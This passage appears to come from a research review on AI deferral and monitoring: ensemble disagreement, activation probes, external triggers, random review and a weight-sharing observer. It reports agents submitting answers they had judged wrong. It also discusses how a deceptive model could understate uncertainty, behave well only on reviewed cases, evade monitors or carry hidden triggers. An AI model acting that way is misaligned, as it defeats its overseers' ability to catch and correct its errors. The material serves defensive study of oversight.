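When models share mistakes, the system defers less often, so it looks better even though more errors get through. The table also shows that deferral depends on two things, how often both models are wrong and how often their wrong answers match. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) combines these in one measure. Among pairs of answers where at least one is wrong, it is the share where both give the same wrong answer. In the table, this share rises from about 4% in the first row to 26% and 37% in the others.

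Adding models brings little improvement if their errors are strongly correlated. When every pair of $n$ estimates has errors with correlation $\rho$, their average is as accurate as that of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.591 between different small models making rough numerical estimates. Thirty estimates are then worth 1.65 independent ones, and no number of models could be worth more than 1.69. Mistakes in the answer key weren't the main cause. An audit flagged 5.5% of the questions, and removing them changed the models' average error per question by only about 5%.

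Larger commercial models also err together on forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Part of this correlation arises because an unlikely outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. The human figures come from earlier research, so different questions may also explain part of the gap.

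All these studies measured ordinary mistakes. They don't show how often deceptive models would deliberately err at the same moment, which could be more or less often than they make the same ordinary mistake.

### What independence would take

Choosing models from different companies still leaves many shared errors. In the Hugging Face data, Kim and colleagues estimated that when two models of average accuracy with different makers and architectures both erred, they gave the same wrong answer about 40% of the time. Sharing a company added about 7 percentage points and sharing an architecture about 8. Among the small models making numerical estimates, those from the same family weren't detectably more alike than the rest.

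In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a second model checked the work of a group of models, and its verdict could replace a single judge's. The judge from Google's Gemma family and the larger judge from Alibaba's Qwen family made more similar errors than the two Qwen judges of different sizes. Replacing the original judge helped most, by 10 percentage points, where the errors of the two stages were least alike, and by 3 points where they were most alike. Six combinations are weak evidence for a general rule, but they suggest choosing models by their measured errors instead of their brand, which requires labelled cases.

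How the system combines the answers also matters. On the Colombian questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, below the 90.5% of the best single model. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so a system that acted only when all 15 agreed would err on at most 1.6% of them. It would also defer every question on which even the weakest model disagreed, which could be most of them. Adding a weaker model for variety also causes unnecessary deferrals, because it will often be wrong when it disagrees with the others.

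Separate training data could make errors more independent, but it would require several training runs. It might also reduce overlap between the models' outputs, so consensus sampling would abstain more often. Protecting against deception would require training methods different enough that no single flaw gave every model the same hidden aim. An attacker who planted a hidden trigger would then need to plant the same one in several models. Kalai and colleagues note that this makes consensus sampling better suited to such triggers than to jailbreaks (prompts that defeat safety training), because one jailbreak often works on many models.

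The system must also run every member on each case. Having a second model score the answer takes much less computation than running a hundred models and requiring them to agree, but it gives the system only one chance to catch a wrong answer. If the disagreement threshold were set by conformal calibration, the system would defer more often to compensate for ordinary shared mistakes, but this would not compensate for a mistake that all the members make only after deployment.

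## Can uncertainty be read from a model's internal activations?

A probe estimates the chance of error from a single model's activations, so it can flag a wrong answer even when the model states it with full confidence and repeats it every time the question is asked. In published comparisons, probes usually rank answers better than stated confidence does, but they often do little better than simpler measures based on output probabilities. Probes fail when the activations lack the relevant information or when new cases differ too much from the training cases.

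### How to build a probe

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, built probes for five open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The procedure has four steps:

1. Have the model answer questions with known answers, ask how confident it is, and record the activations at one layer just before it replies.
2. Label each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
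3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the activations.
4. Test the probe on other questions.

The fitted probe computes

$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, often several thousand numbers, $w$ gives each one a weight and $b$ is a constant. The function $\sigma$ turns the weighted sum into a probability that the answer is right. A sum of 0 gives 50% and a sum of 2.2 gives 90%, so a rule that defers below 90% defers whenever the sum is below 2.2.

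About a thousand labelled questions were enough for Kale to fit a probe. With so little data, more complicated probes did worse. On factual questions, logistic regression had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.10, compared with 0.33 for a small neural network.

Logistic regression fits the probe by minimising the log score, a proper scoring rule. Fitting changes only $w$ and $b$, so it does not reward the model for exaggerating its confidence. The probe also does not use the model's stated confidence. But it still depends on the model's representations, so if two cases produce identical activations, every probe must give them the same probability, even if the model is right about one and wrong about the other.

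### Doubt in the wording and doubt about the answer

The activations contain more than one kind of uncertainty. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, looked for the part that determines how hesitant an answer sounds. They collected the questions that a model answered with the most and the least doubt in its wording, as rated by another language model. They then averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other:

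$$r = \bar h_{\text{hesitant}} - \bar h_{\text{assertive}}$$

Adding a multiple of $r$ to a model's activations made its answers more hesitant, and subtracting it made them more assertive. This worked in all three models tested, and a direction found on one set of trivia questions also worked on two others. Verbal uncertainty is a linear feature in the sense that moving the activations along a single direction changes it.

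The doubt a model expresses in its wording is only loosely related to how much its answers vary in meaning, which is measured by semantic entropy. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between the two was 0.59 on one question set, 0.38 on another and 0.05 on the third. On the third set, the model's wording gave users almost no indication of whether it would give a different answer next time.

Ji and colleagues used the direction to make answers more hesitant when semantic entropy was high. In the Llama model, the share of questions with a confident wrong answer fell from 32.4% to 22.3%. Refusals rose from 19.1% to 27.9%, and right answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4%.

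Given these results, the labels in a probe's training data need to record whether each answer was right, because a probe fitted to stated confidence would reproduce the errors in that confidence. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) fits separate probes for correctness and stated confidence to activations from the same 3,000 trials.

### Compared with stated confidence

Kale compared each probe with the confidence that the same model stated after answering. The table shows averages over the five open models.

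| Questions | Probe's AUROC before the answer | Probe's AUROC after the answer | Gain in AUROC over stated confidence, after the answer | Reduction in ECE, after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Logic | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Mathematics | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

The probes were better on all three kinds of question, although Kale gives no confidence intervals for the gains. With an AUROC of 0.67 in mathematics, the probes still rank a wrong answer above a right one about a third of the time. Probes on the middle layers were usually better calibrated than those on the last layers.

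Probing after the answer improves the signal but takes 2.2 to 2.5 times as much computation. Kale also trained predictors to estimate the later probe's output from the activations before the answer. These recovered 66% of the improvement in AUROC on factual questions and 32% in mathematics. A system could use such a predictor to defer a question without first generating an answer.

The experiment doesn't show how much a probe would add to a frontier model. OpenAI and Anthropic don't give outside researchers access to their models' activations, so Kale could test only the stated confidence of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On mathematics, their stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.79, well above those of the open models, which leaves less room for a probe to improve on it.

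### Compared with other signals

Stated confidence is often a weak signal, so beating it with a probe doesn't show that a system needs access to activations. Output probabilities come from the same run with almost no extra computation. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji, 2025) compared probes with the probability of the chosen answer on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and with semantic entropy on trivia questions. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) made a similar comparison for models that write code. For mathematics, *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) used a different kind of baseline, which predicted errors from eleven features of the written solution, such as how often the model backtracked.

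| Task and model | Probe's AUROC | Other signal's AUROC | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Qwen3 8B | 0.829 | 0.650 (answer probability) | Dakhmouche and colleagues |
| MMLU, Ministral 8B | 0.795 | 0.791 (answer probability) | Dakhmouche and colleagues |
| Trivia, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.877 | 0.829 (semantic entropy) | Dakhmouche and colleagues |
| Code, DiffuCoder 7B | 0.842 | 0.838 (output entropy) | *A Heckler in the Hidden State* |
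| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.677 | 0.703 (output probability) | *A Heckler in the Hidden State* |
| Mathematics, Qwen3 8B | 0.81 | 0.77 (features of the text) | Subhnil and colleagues |

The largest gain came from a model whose output probability ranked answers unusually badly. On trivia, the probe beat semantic entropy in all four models that Dakhmouche and colleagues tested, and semantic entropy also requires the model to generate several answers to each question. On code, the probe did about as well as output entropy in one model and worse than output probability in the other. In mathematics, the gain was statistically distinguishable from zero but smaller than 0.05, the minimum gain that Subhnil and colleagues had decided in advance to count.

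*Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) contains the most careful comparison, though it concerns a different prediction. It uses physics problems in four versions that differ only in an irrelevant detail. One problem asks for the kinetic energy of a moving object and also mentions the floor area of the laboratory. Qwen2.5 7B gave the right answer every time, but the probability it assigned to that answer fell by nearly two thirds when the floor area rose from 10 to 80 square metres.

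A probe predicted which problems would show such a drop with an AUROC of 0.760 (95% interval 0.675 to 0.838). A classifier that used only the entropy of the model's next-word probabilities, fitted to the same labels, reached 0.727. When Mishra and colleagues scored both on the same resampled sets of problems, the probe scored 0.033 higher, with an interval from −0.074 to 0.141. With only 135 problems, they couldn't tell which signal predicted the drops better. They had also chosen the best of 28 layers for the probe without adjusting the interval for that choice.

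The entropy classifier did slightly better than the probe on one measure that matters for deferral, the share of sensitive problems missed. With thresholds that wrongly flagged 10% of the stable problems, the entropy classifier missed 64% of the sensitive ones and the probe missed 71%. The probe would have looked much more useful if it had been compared only with weaker baselines, such as a classifier that used only the words of the problem (AUROC 0.651) or a language model asked to judge the problems (AUROC 0.480).

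A probe can also do well by recognising hard questions instead of wrong answers. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that activations from early in the reasoning added little to predictions of correctness across questions once the baseline included each question's difficulty. The activations still helped separate right from wrong answers to the same question, which a measure of difficulty can't do.

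### Errors that a calibrated probe misses

Subhnil and colleagues examined the wrong answers their probe missed. They restarted the model from several points in each faulty solution and counted how often it reached the right answer. They used these counts to divide the failures into problems the model could almost never solve, solutions ruined by a single step, and solutions the model could still have corrected.

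The probe was well calibrated overall, but in the 8-billion-parameter model it gave many wrong solutions at least a 50% chance of being right. It did so for 81% of solutions that one step had ruined, roughly the same share of solutions to problems beyond the model's ability, and 47% of solutions that the model could still have corrected. Wrong answers were a minority of all cases, so the probe could be calibrated on average and still miss most of them.

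This pattern is the reverse of what deferral needs. The model may fix a correctable solution by trying again, but a problem beyond its ability needs a human. Subhnil and colleagues trained another probe on the success rates of the restarts, and it gave lower scores to the ruined solutions than to the correctable ones. The two probes' training also differed in other ways, so the labels may not explain the whole change. But the same activations supported both rankings, so a designer can't assume that a probe trained only on right and wrong answers will flag the cases that most need a human.

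Probes also didn't solve the problem Theron found with confidence stated step by step. No individual probe located the step that ruined a solution more accurately than a rule based only on the solution's length.

### When the activations lack the information

A probe can fail because the activations don't contain the information, because the probe doesn't transfer to new cases, or because training has changed the activations since the probe was fitted. Fitting a new probe to fresh labelled cases helps to distinguish these. If the new probe works, the information was there, and the old probe either didn't transfer or was out of date. If the new probe also does no better than chance, the information is probably missing, or present only in a form that this kind of probe can't use.

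A video game provides an early example of missing information. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall, because running right had always earned the reward in training.

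The agent could ask a second agent, trained on the new levels, what to do. Trinh and colleagues tried triggering these requests with five signals based on the agent's action probabilities, such as the probability of the most likely action falling below a threshold. With these signals, the agent rarely asked when it reached the coin and mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had already made the mistake. Asking equally often but at random worked significantly better. They also tried triggering requests with a detector of unusual inputs, run on the agent's activations. The agent then asked throughout the level and did about as well as with random asking, but its requests had no apparent connection to the coin.

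To find out why, they trained two more policies on the new levels, only to decide when to ask. The policy that saw the screen asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy that received only the agent's activations asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it. This policy mostly asked near ledges, where the coin often was.

Trinh and colleagues concluded that the activations apparently didn't represent the coin at all. They used only one late layer, so an earlier layer may have held some trace of it. But if the coin doesn't affect the activations, no threshold or probe based on them can detect that it has moved.

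### When a probe doesn't transfer

Even if the activations contain information about uncertainty, a probe trained on one set of questions may not find it in another. Kale trained each probe on 500 questions, using the activations before the answer. The probes' average expected calibration error (ECE) was about 0.23 on questions from the same source and 0.31 on a different set of the same kind. The predictors of the later probe's estimate also became less accurate, and they showed no consistent advantage when moved between factual, logical and mathematical questions.

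Mishra and colleagues found a possible reason in their physics problems. They fitted separate probes for two kinds of irrelevant detail, and the probes' weight vectors were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.018. A probe for one kind would therefore pick up almost nothing along the direction that predicted the other. Verbal uncertainty transferred better, since a single direction worked across all three question sets.

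A probe also needs examples of the model's errors, which become harder to collect as models improve. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, fitted probes to 1,000 easy questions, of which each model got more than 90% right, and then tested the probes on harder questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Llama 3.1 8B got 24.7% right and its probe had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.55.

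To solve this, Hager and colleagues made the model get easy questions wrong. One method, dropout, switches off a random share of the signals inside the network. Another, unlearning, trains the model to do worse on selected questions. They then fitted the probe to the impaired model and used it on the original. This works only if artificial and real uncertainty look similar in the activations.

For the Llama model on GPQA, dropout reduced the ECE from 0.55 to 0.18, but the AUROC fell from 0.69 to 0.62. Across 12 combinations of model, test and probe position, dropout improved the Brier score in 11 and lowered the AUROC in 6. The method therefore mainly corrects overconfidence. This helps a system that defers when its confidence is below a fixed threshold, but not one that defers a fixed share of cases.

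Dropout could also cause needless deferrals. On an easy test, where Microsoft's Phi-4 got 97.9% of answers right, dropout raised one probe's ECE from 0.008 to 0.181. Because so few answers were wrong, nearly all of that calibration error must come from understated confidence. Unlearning usually did less damage than dropout on easy questions but also helped less on hard ones.

Making the questions ambiguous instead of impairing the model didn't help. Ambiguity creates aleatoric uncertainty, and probes trained to recognise it did no better on questions where the model lacked knowledge. The cause of the model's errors affects what a probe learns, so a designer can't train one on just any cases the model gets wrong.

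### When training changes the activations

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) claim in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* that some post-training partly removes information about a model's chance of error from its activations. They compared reasoning models with the models they were built from, training probes on the activations to predict whether answers to trivia questions were right. Probe accuracy fell from 54.5% to 34.4% for a model further trained only with reinforcement learning (RL), but rose from 68.1% to 70.8% for one trained on worked examples and then with RL.

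These numbers are weak evidence. Nine of the ten reported probe accuracies match, to the decimal, the share of trivia questions that the same models answered correctly. The probes were tested on a random fifth of the questions, so a mistake in the table seems more likely than a coincidence. One probe has a reported accuracy of 15.5% for a model that got 15.5% of its answers right. Predicting "wrong" every time would have been about 84.5% accurate.

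Yao and colleagues also measured calibration from agreement among ten answers, a measure that doesn't depend on the probes. The expected calibration error (ECE) rose from about 0.11 to 0.16 for the model trained only with RL and fell from 0.15 to 0.12 for the model trained with both stages. This suggests that the training method affects how well agreement tracks accuracy, but it doesn't suggest that the activations lost the information. The comparison used finished models trained on different data, so differences other than the training method may have contributed.

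More recent evidence suggests that information about uncertainty can remain in a model's activations after RL, even when the model doesn't state it. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) tested reasoning models on four sets of factual questions. Their stated confidence was too high, but a linear probe on the activations where the answer begins was well calibrated. These models' overconfidence therefore came at least partly from how they expressed their uncertainty, not from missing information in the activations.

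## Must the decision to defer be taken outside the model?

Even if a model's activations contain an accurate estimate of its uncertainty, the system defers only if something compares that estimate with a threshold and then stops to ask. The decision has three parts: computing the signal, setting the threshold and carrying out the handover. Designers can put each part inside the model or outside it. They can move the threshold and the handover outside with little loss, but computing the signal there is harder because the model may hold information about its errors that nothing else has.

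| Arrangement | Signal | Who sets the threshold | What carries out the handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with a tool for asking questions | The model's own judgment | The model | The model |
| KnowNo robot | The model's output probabilities | Engineers, from labelled cases | Software |
| Probe | A classifier that reads the activations | Engineers | Software |
| Ensemble | Disagreement among several models | Engineers | Software |
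| Approval for listed actions | The type of action | Operators | Software |
| Random review | A random number | Operators | Software |

A model that understates its uncertainty can prevent every deferral in the first arrangement, but in the last, its report doesn't affect which cases a human sees.

### Doubt that leads to no question

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues at the data company Scale AI (2026) tested agents that control all three parts. They introduced three to five gaps into each of 300 programming and database tasks by removing necessary details or making them ambiguous or contradictory. One database task asks about "quick pit stops" without saying how short a stop has to be. The agent can discover many of the gaps only by exploring the code or the database. It can put questions to a tool that simulates a knowledgeable colleague, and the tool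 supplies the necessary detail if the question targets a gap.

The table shows the results on the database tasks, where a pass means that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Passed with full information | Passed with the tool | Gaps it asked about | Questions that targeted a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
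| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

With the tool, none of the four models passed more than 10% of the programming tasks. The newer GPT-5.5 passed 32% of them and 27% of the database tasks.

A language model then sorted more than 3,600 records of failed attempts by cause. In a summary of *HiL-Bench* on the company's blog, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report that Claude recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway in 45% of its "alignment failures". The full paper defines an alignment failure as pursuing the wrong objective or inventing information to finish the task. In the 45%, the agent had explicit evidence that its output was wrong. In the typical example, Claude reasons that a task is impossible and then submits an empty result.

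The percentage comes from only 20 alignment failures on database tasks, nine of them of this kind, in a condition where the agent had no tool for asking for help. With the tool, the count was eight of 20, or 40%, with a 95% interval of about 22% to 61%. The other models' rates with the tool were between 29% and 35%, so the samples are too small to show that Claude differs from them. The results do suggest that a model can detect a problem and still not ask for help when it has a way to do so.

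When a model writes that a task is impossible but submits an answer anyway, software outside the model could block the submission and send the case to a human. This wouldn't help with the typical failure of the GPT models, which reasoned from a wrong belief without noticing a gap in their knowledge. Their text then contained no signal that the software could use to trigger a handover. Such beliefs accounted for 76% to 89% of their reasoning failures on database tasks.

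Training can also improve the handover. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward equal to the share of gaps found. The model's combined score for finding gaps and asking relevant questions rose by 28 points on database tasks and 17 on programming tasks. Training on either kind of task also improved performance on the other. However, every task contained gaps, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would refrain from asking questions when nothing was missing.

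This reward also fixes a threshold inside the model. On a task with four gaps, finding a new one earns $0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55$, so a question is worth asking if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding one. An operator with fewer reviewers would have to retrain the model to raise that threshold, but could raise one set in software by changing a number.

### Doubt lost between components

When a system passes work through a chain of models and tools, information about uncertainty can be lost along the way. In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the term "confidence laundering" for cases where one component passes on an uncertain decision in a form that doesn't show the uncertainty, such as a search query, and the next component relies on it too heavily.

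Suppose an agent is choosing among three search queries. In one case it gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, and in another 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. It sends the first query both times. A trigger that receives only the query has to give both cases the same score, even though the second case was nearly a tie.

Unreported uncertainty can also accumulate across components. If five components are each right 90% of the time when their input is right, and any error makes the final answer wrong, the final answer is right only $0.9^5$, or 59%, of the time. The last component can still accurately report 90% confidence in its own step, so a system that defers only when that report is below 85% would act.

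Shi and colleagues had a small Qwen model answer questions with the help of web searches. They labelled each question as certain or uncertain by the semantic entropy of 20 sampled answers, then tried to recover this label from what the model passed on in a handoff.

| Information passed on | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Answer alone | 0.618 |
| Answer and an uncertainty score | 0.667 |
| Answer and a description of the uncertainty in words | 0.785 |
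| Answer and internal activations | 0.874 |

They conclude that a single number loses too much information. The experiment shows only that the particular score they used was weak, because a predictor that ranks the questions from their activations also produces one number per question, and the system could pass that number on. Their better argument is that the next component can't determine from a number what kind of help the system needs. An ambiguous request calls for a question to the user, while thin evidence calls for another search. Like semantic entropy, the labels also fail to detect repeated mistakes.

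An outside trigger that checks only the final answer may defer too late. It needs a signal from each step where a component made an uncertain choice.

### Triggers that need no report

Some triggers avoid the problem of misreporting because they don't use the model's uncertainty at all. Chow's rule implies such a trigger for high-stakes actions. If the loss from an error is $L$ times the loss from a review, the system should act without review only when its chance of error is at most $1/L$. When $L$ is a million, engineers would need about three million error-free cases to show with 95% confidence that the system meets this standard. They will rarely have that evidence, so a human should approve every such action, however confident the model is.

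Operators can list these actions, such as deleting backups or sending patient records outside the hospital, and software can withhold the necessary passwords until someone approves. This would prevent the model in the earlier example from copying the records without approval, even though it was truthful about being 99% sure it could copy them. Spending limits should apply to the running total, because a model could split one large payment into many small ones. The list should also account for circumstances, since deleting a file is reversible only while another copy exists.

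A trigger for unfamiliar inputs, like the distance check that Plaut and colleagues analysed, also works without the model's confidence. But it doesn't protect against errors or deception on familiar inputs. If it measures distance using the model's activations, it can miss a change that the activations don't represent, as with the moved coin.

Random review covers familiar cases too. Suppose a system makes 100 hidden errors among its confident decisions, and software sends a random 2% of these decisions to reviewers who recognise every error they see. The chance of catching at least one is

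$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$$

If the reviewers recognise only half the errors, it falls to 63%. The chance also depends heavily on how many errors there are.

| Share of decisions reviewed | 1 error | 10 errors | 100 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If reviewers check a random 2% of cases, a disastrous first error has a 98% chance of escaping review. On average, 49 errors take effect before reviewers catch one. Random review is therefore much better at revealing a recurring fault than at preventing a single catastrophe. Even when reviewers catch an error, they can prevent it only if they review the case before the system acts.

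Operators can combine random review with a rule that gives high-stakes decisions a greater chance of review. If reviewers have time to check 200 of 10,000 decisions and choose them purely at random, each decision has a 2% chance of review. If 500 of the decisions are hard to reverse and get 150 of the reviews, their chance rises to 30%, while the chance for the rest falls to about 0.5%. Software should draw the random number after the model has committed to its decision, so that the model can't behave well only on the cases a human will check.

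### Asking when help would improve the result

Kiyani and colleagues base the decision on the expected benefit of help instead of on confidence. For questions with a checkable answer, this benefit is the probability that the system would be wrong alone but right with help. They prove that, for any tolerated share of missed opportunities, the system makes the fewest requests if it asks for help whenever this probability exceeds a threshold.

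In a hypothetical example, a system receives two referrals. It has a 60% chance of being right on the first, but specialists disagree about such cases, and help would correct an error only 5% of the time. It has an 85% chance of being right on the second, and help would correct an error 14% of the time. A rule that defers below 80% confidence sends only the first referral to a human, while one that defers when the expected benefit exceeds 10% sends only the second.

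The true benefit is unknown in advance, so an algorithm outside the model estimates it with a score $s$. The system always asks if $s$ reaches the threshold $\lambda$, and otherwise asks with a small probability $\mu$. After each request, the algorithm updates the threshold:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda - \eta\,\frac{g}{p}\Bigl[(1-p)\,\mathbf{1}\{s<\lambda\} - \alpha\Bigr]$$

Here $g$ is 1 if help improved the result and 0 if not, $p$ is the probability with which the system asked in that case, $\alpha$ is the tolerated share of missed opportunities, and $\eta$ sets the step size. The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{s<\lambda\}$ is 1 when the score was below the threshold. With $\mu = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, a useful request with a score above the threshold raises the threshold by $0.1\eta$. A useful request with a score below it, made only by chance, lowers the threshold by $17\eta$. This change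 is 170 times as large because the request represents many similar cases that the system didn't check.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that the share of missed opportunities stays near $\alpha$ whatever score the algorithm uses. The random checks continue in deployment, which addresses a gap in conformal calibration. If a model starts to misreport after its initial tests, the checks will find missed opportunities and lower the threshold.

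The proven margin shrinks slowly, though. With $\mu = 0.05$ and 95% confidence, the bound comes within about 10 percentage points of $\alpha$ only after more than 70,000 cases where help would have made a difference. In the experiments, the algorithm settled near its target much sooner. The guarantee also weights every missed opportunity equally, so a deceptive model could stay within the limit while avoiding review on the most harmful cases. Someone must also be able to tell whether help improved the result. The measure leaves out cases where help turns a right answer into a wrong one.

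The experiments compared this outside trigger with models that decided for themselves when to ask. They covered medical diagnosis, database questions, household planning and mathematics, with three models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. At the same rate of missed opportunities, triggers based on scores learned from a representation of the task produced fewer requests than the model's own decisions in all 12 combinations of task and model. Adding the model's confidence to that representation produced fewer requests in 11 of the 12. A threshold on the model's confidence alone was erratic, and sometimes produced many more requests than the model's own decisions. These are older and smaller models, so the advantage could differ for current ones.

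### An observer that shares the model's weights

The best signal may still come from inside. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes an observer that is a second role of the same network. It answers questions about the assistant in the third person, such as whether the assistant lied, and the assistant never sees its answers. The researchers built it on Qwen3.6-27B in two stages:

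1. They trained the observer on about 45,000 questions and answers. Half asked it to predict what the assistant would do, and half asked about responses that the assistant had written under a hidden instruction, such as to adopt a persona.
2. They used reinforcement learning on harder predictions, for example how often a behaviour would occur if the user's request changed in a certain way. A Brier score compared the prediction with what the assistant actually did.

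Additional training in both stages kept the assistant's behaviour close to the original. The researchers then tested several methods on five kinds of misbehaviour, including flattery, false claims and cheating on programming tests.

| Method, without written reasoning | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer with the assistant's weights | 0.907 |
| Asking an assistant trained to be honest | 0.864 |
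| Outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Separately trained decoder of the activations | 0.796 |
| Asking the original assistant | 0.776 |
| Two outside models trained on the observer's data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The flattery test suggests why shared weights help. The observer had to say whether the assistant would have reached a different conclusion if the user hadn't given an opinion. The transcript doesn't contain the answer, but a network with the assistant's weights can draw on the computation that would produce it. The observer's advantage was largest on this test and on one about whether the assistant's values influenced its numerical estimates.

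The comparison with the two outside models exaggerates the observer's advantage, because they did much worse than the outside model that read transcripts without this training. The more useful comparison is between the observer's AUROC of 0.907 and that model's 0.828. When each method reasoned before answering, the two scored about the same, at 0.823 and 0.822. The tests covered only one assistant, and the cheating test had only 40 cases. The AUROCs also don't show whether a fixed deferral threshold would work.

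The researchers didn't test models with hidden aims, and there are reasons to doubt that the result would carry over to them. The training labels come from samples of the assistant's behaviour, so if a deceptive assistant behaved well in those samples, the observer would learn to predict good behaviour. The observer could also answer every checkable question accurately and lie only about the hidden aim, for which no label exists. Because both roles share weights, the same aim could influence both. Training the observer made the assistant easier to monitor, so an influence in the other direction is plausible. However, the observer's training rewards only accuracy, and might bring out knowledge that the assistant role conceals. An experiment could test this by giving a model a known hidden aim before training the observer. The researchers also advise against training the assistant on the observer's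 reports, since this could teach it to evade the observer.

A system can use both kinds of monitor and defer when either raises an alarm. If the observer misses 20% of ordinary errors, an outside model misses 30%, and their misses are independent, together they miss 6%. If a deceptive model stops the observer from flagging any errors, the outside model still catches 70% of them, provided its miss rate stays the same. Using both monitors also causes more needless deferrals. If each wrongly flags 10% of good decisions, also independently, together they send 19% of good decisions to a human.
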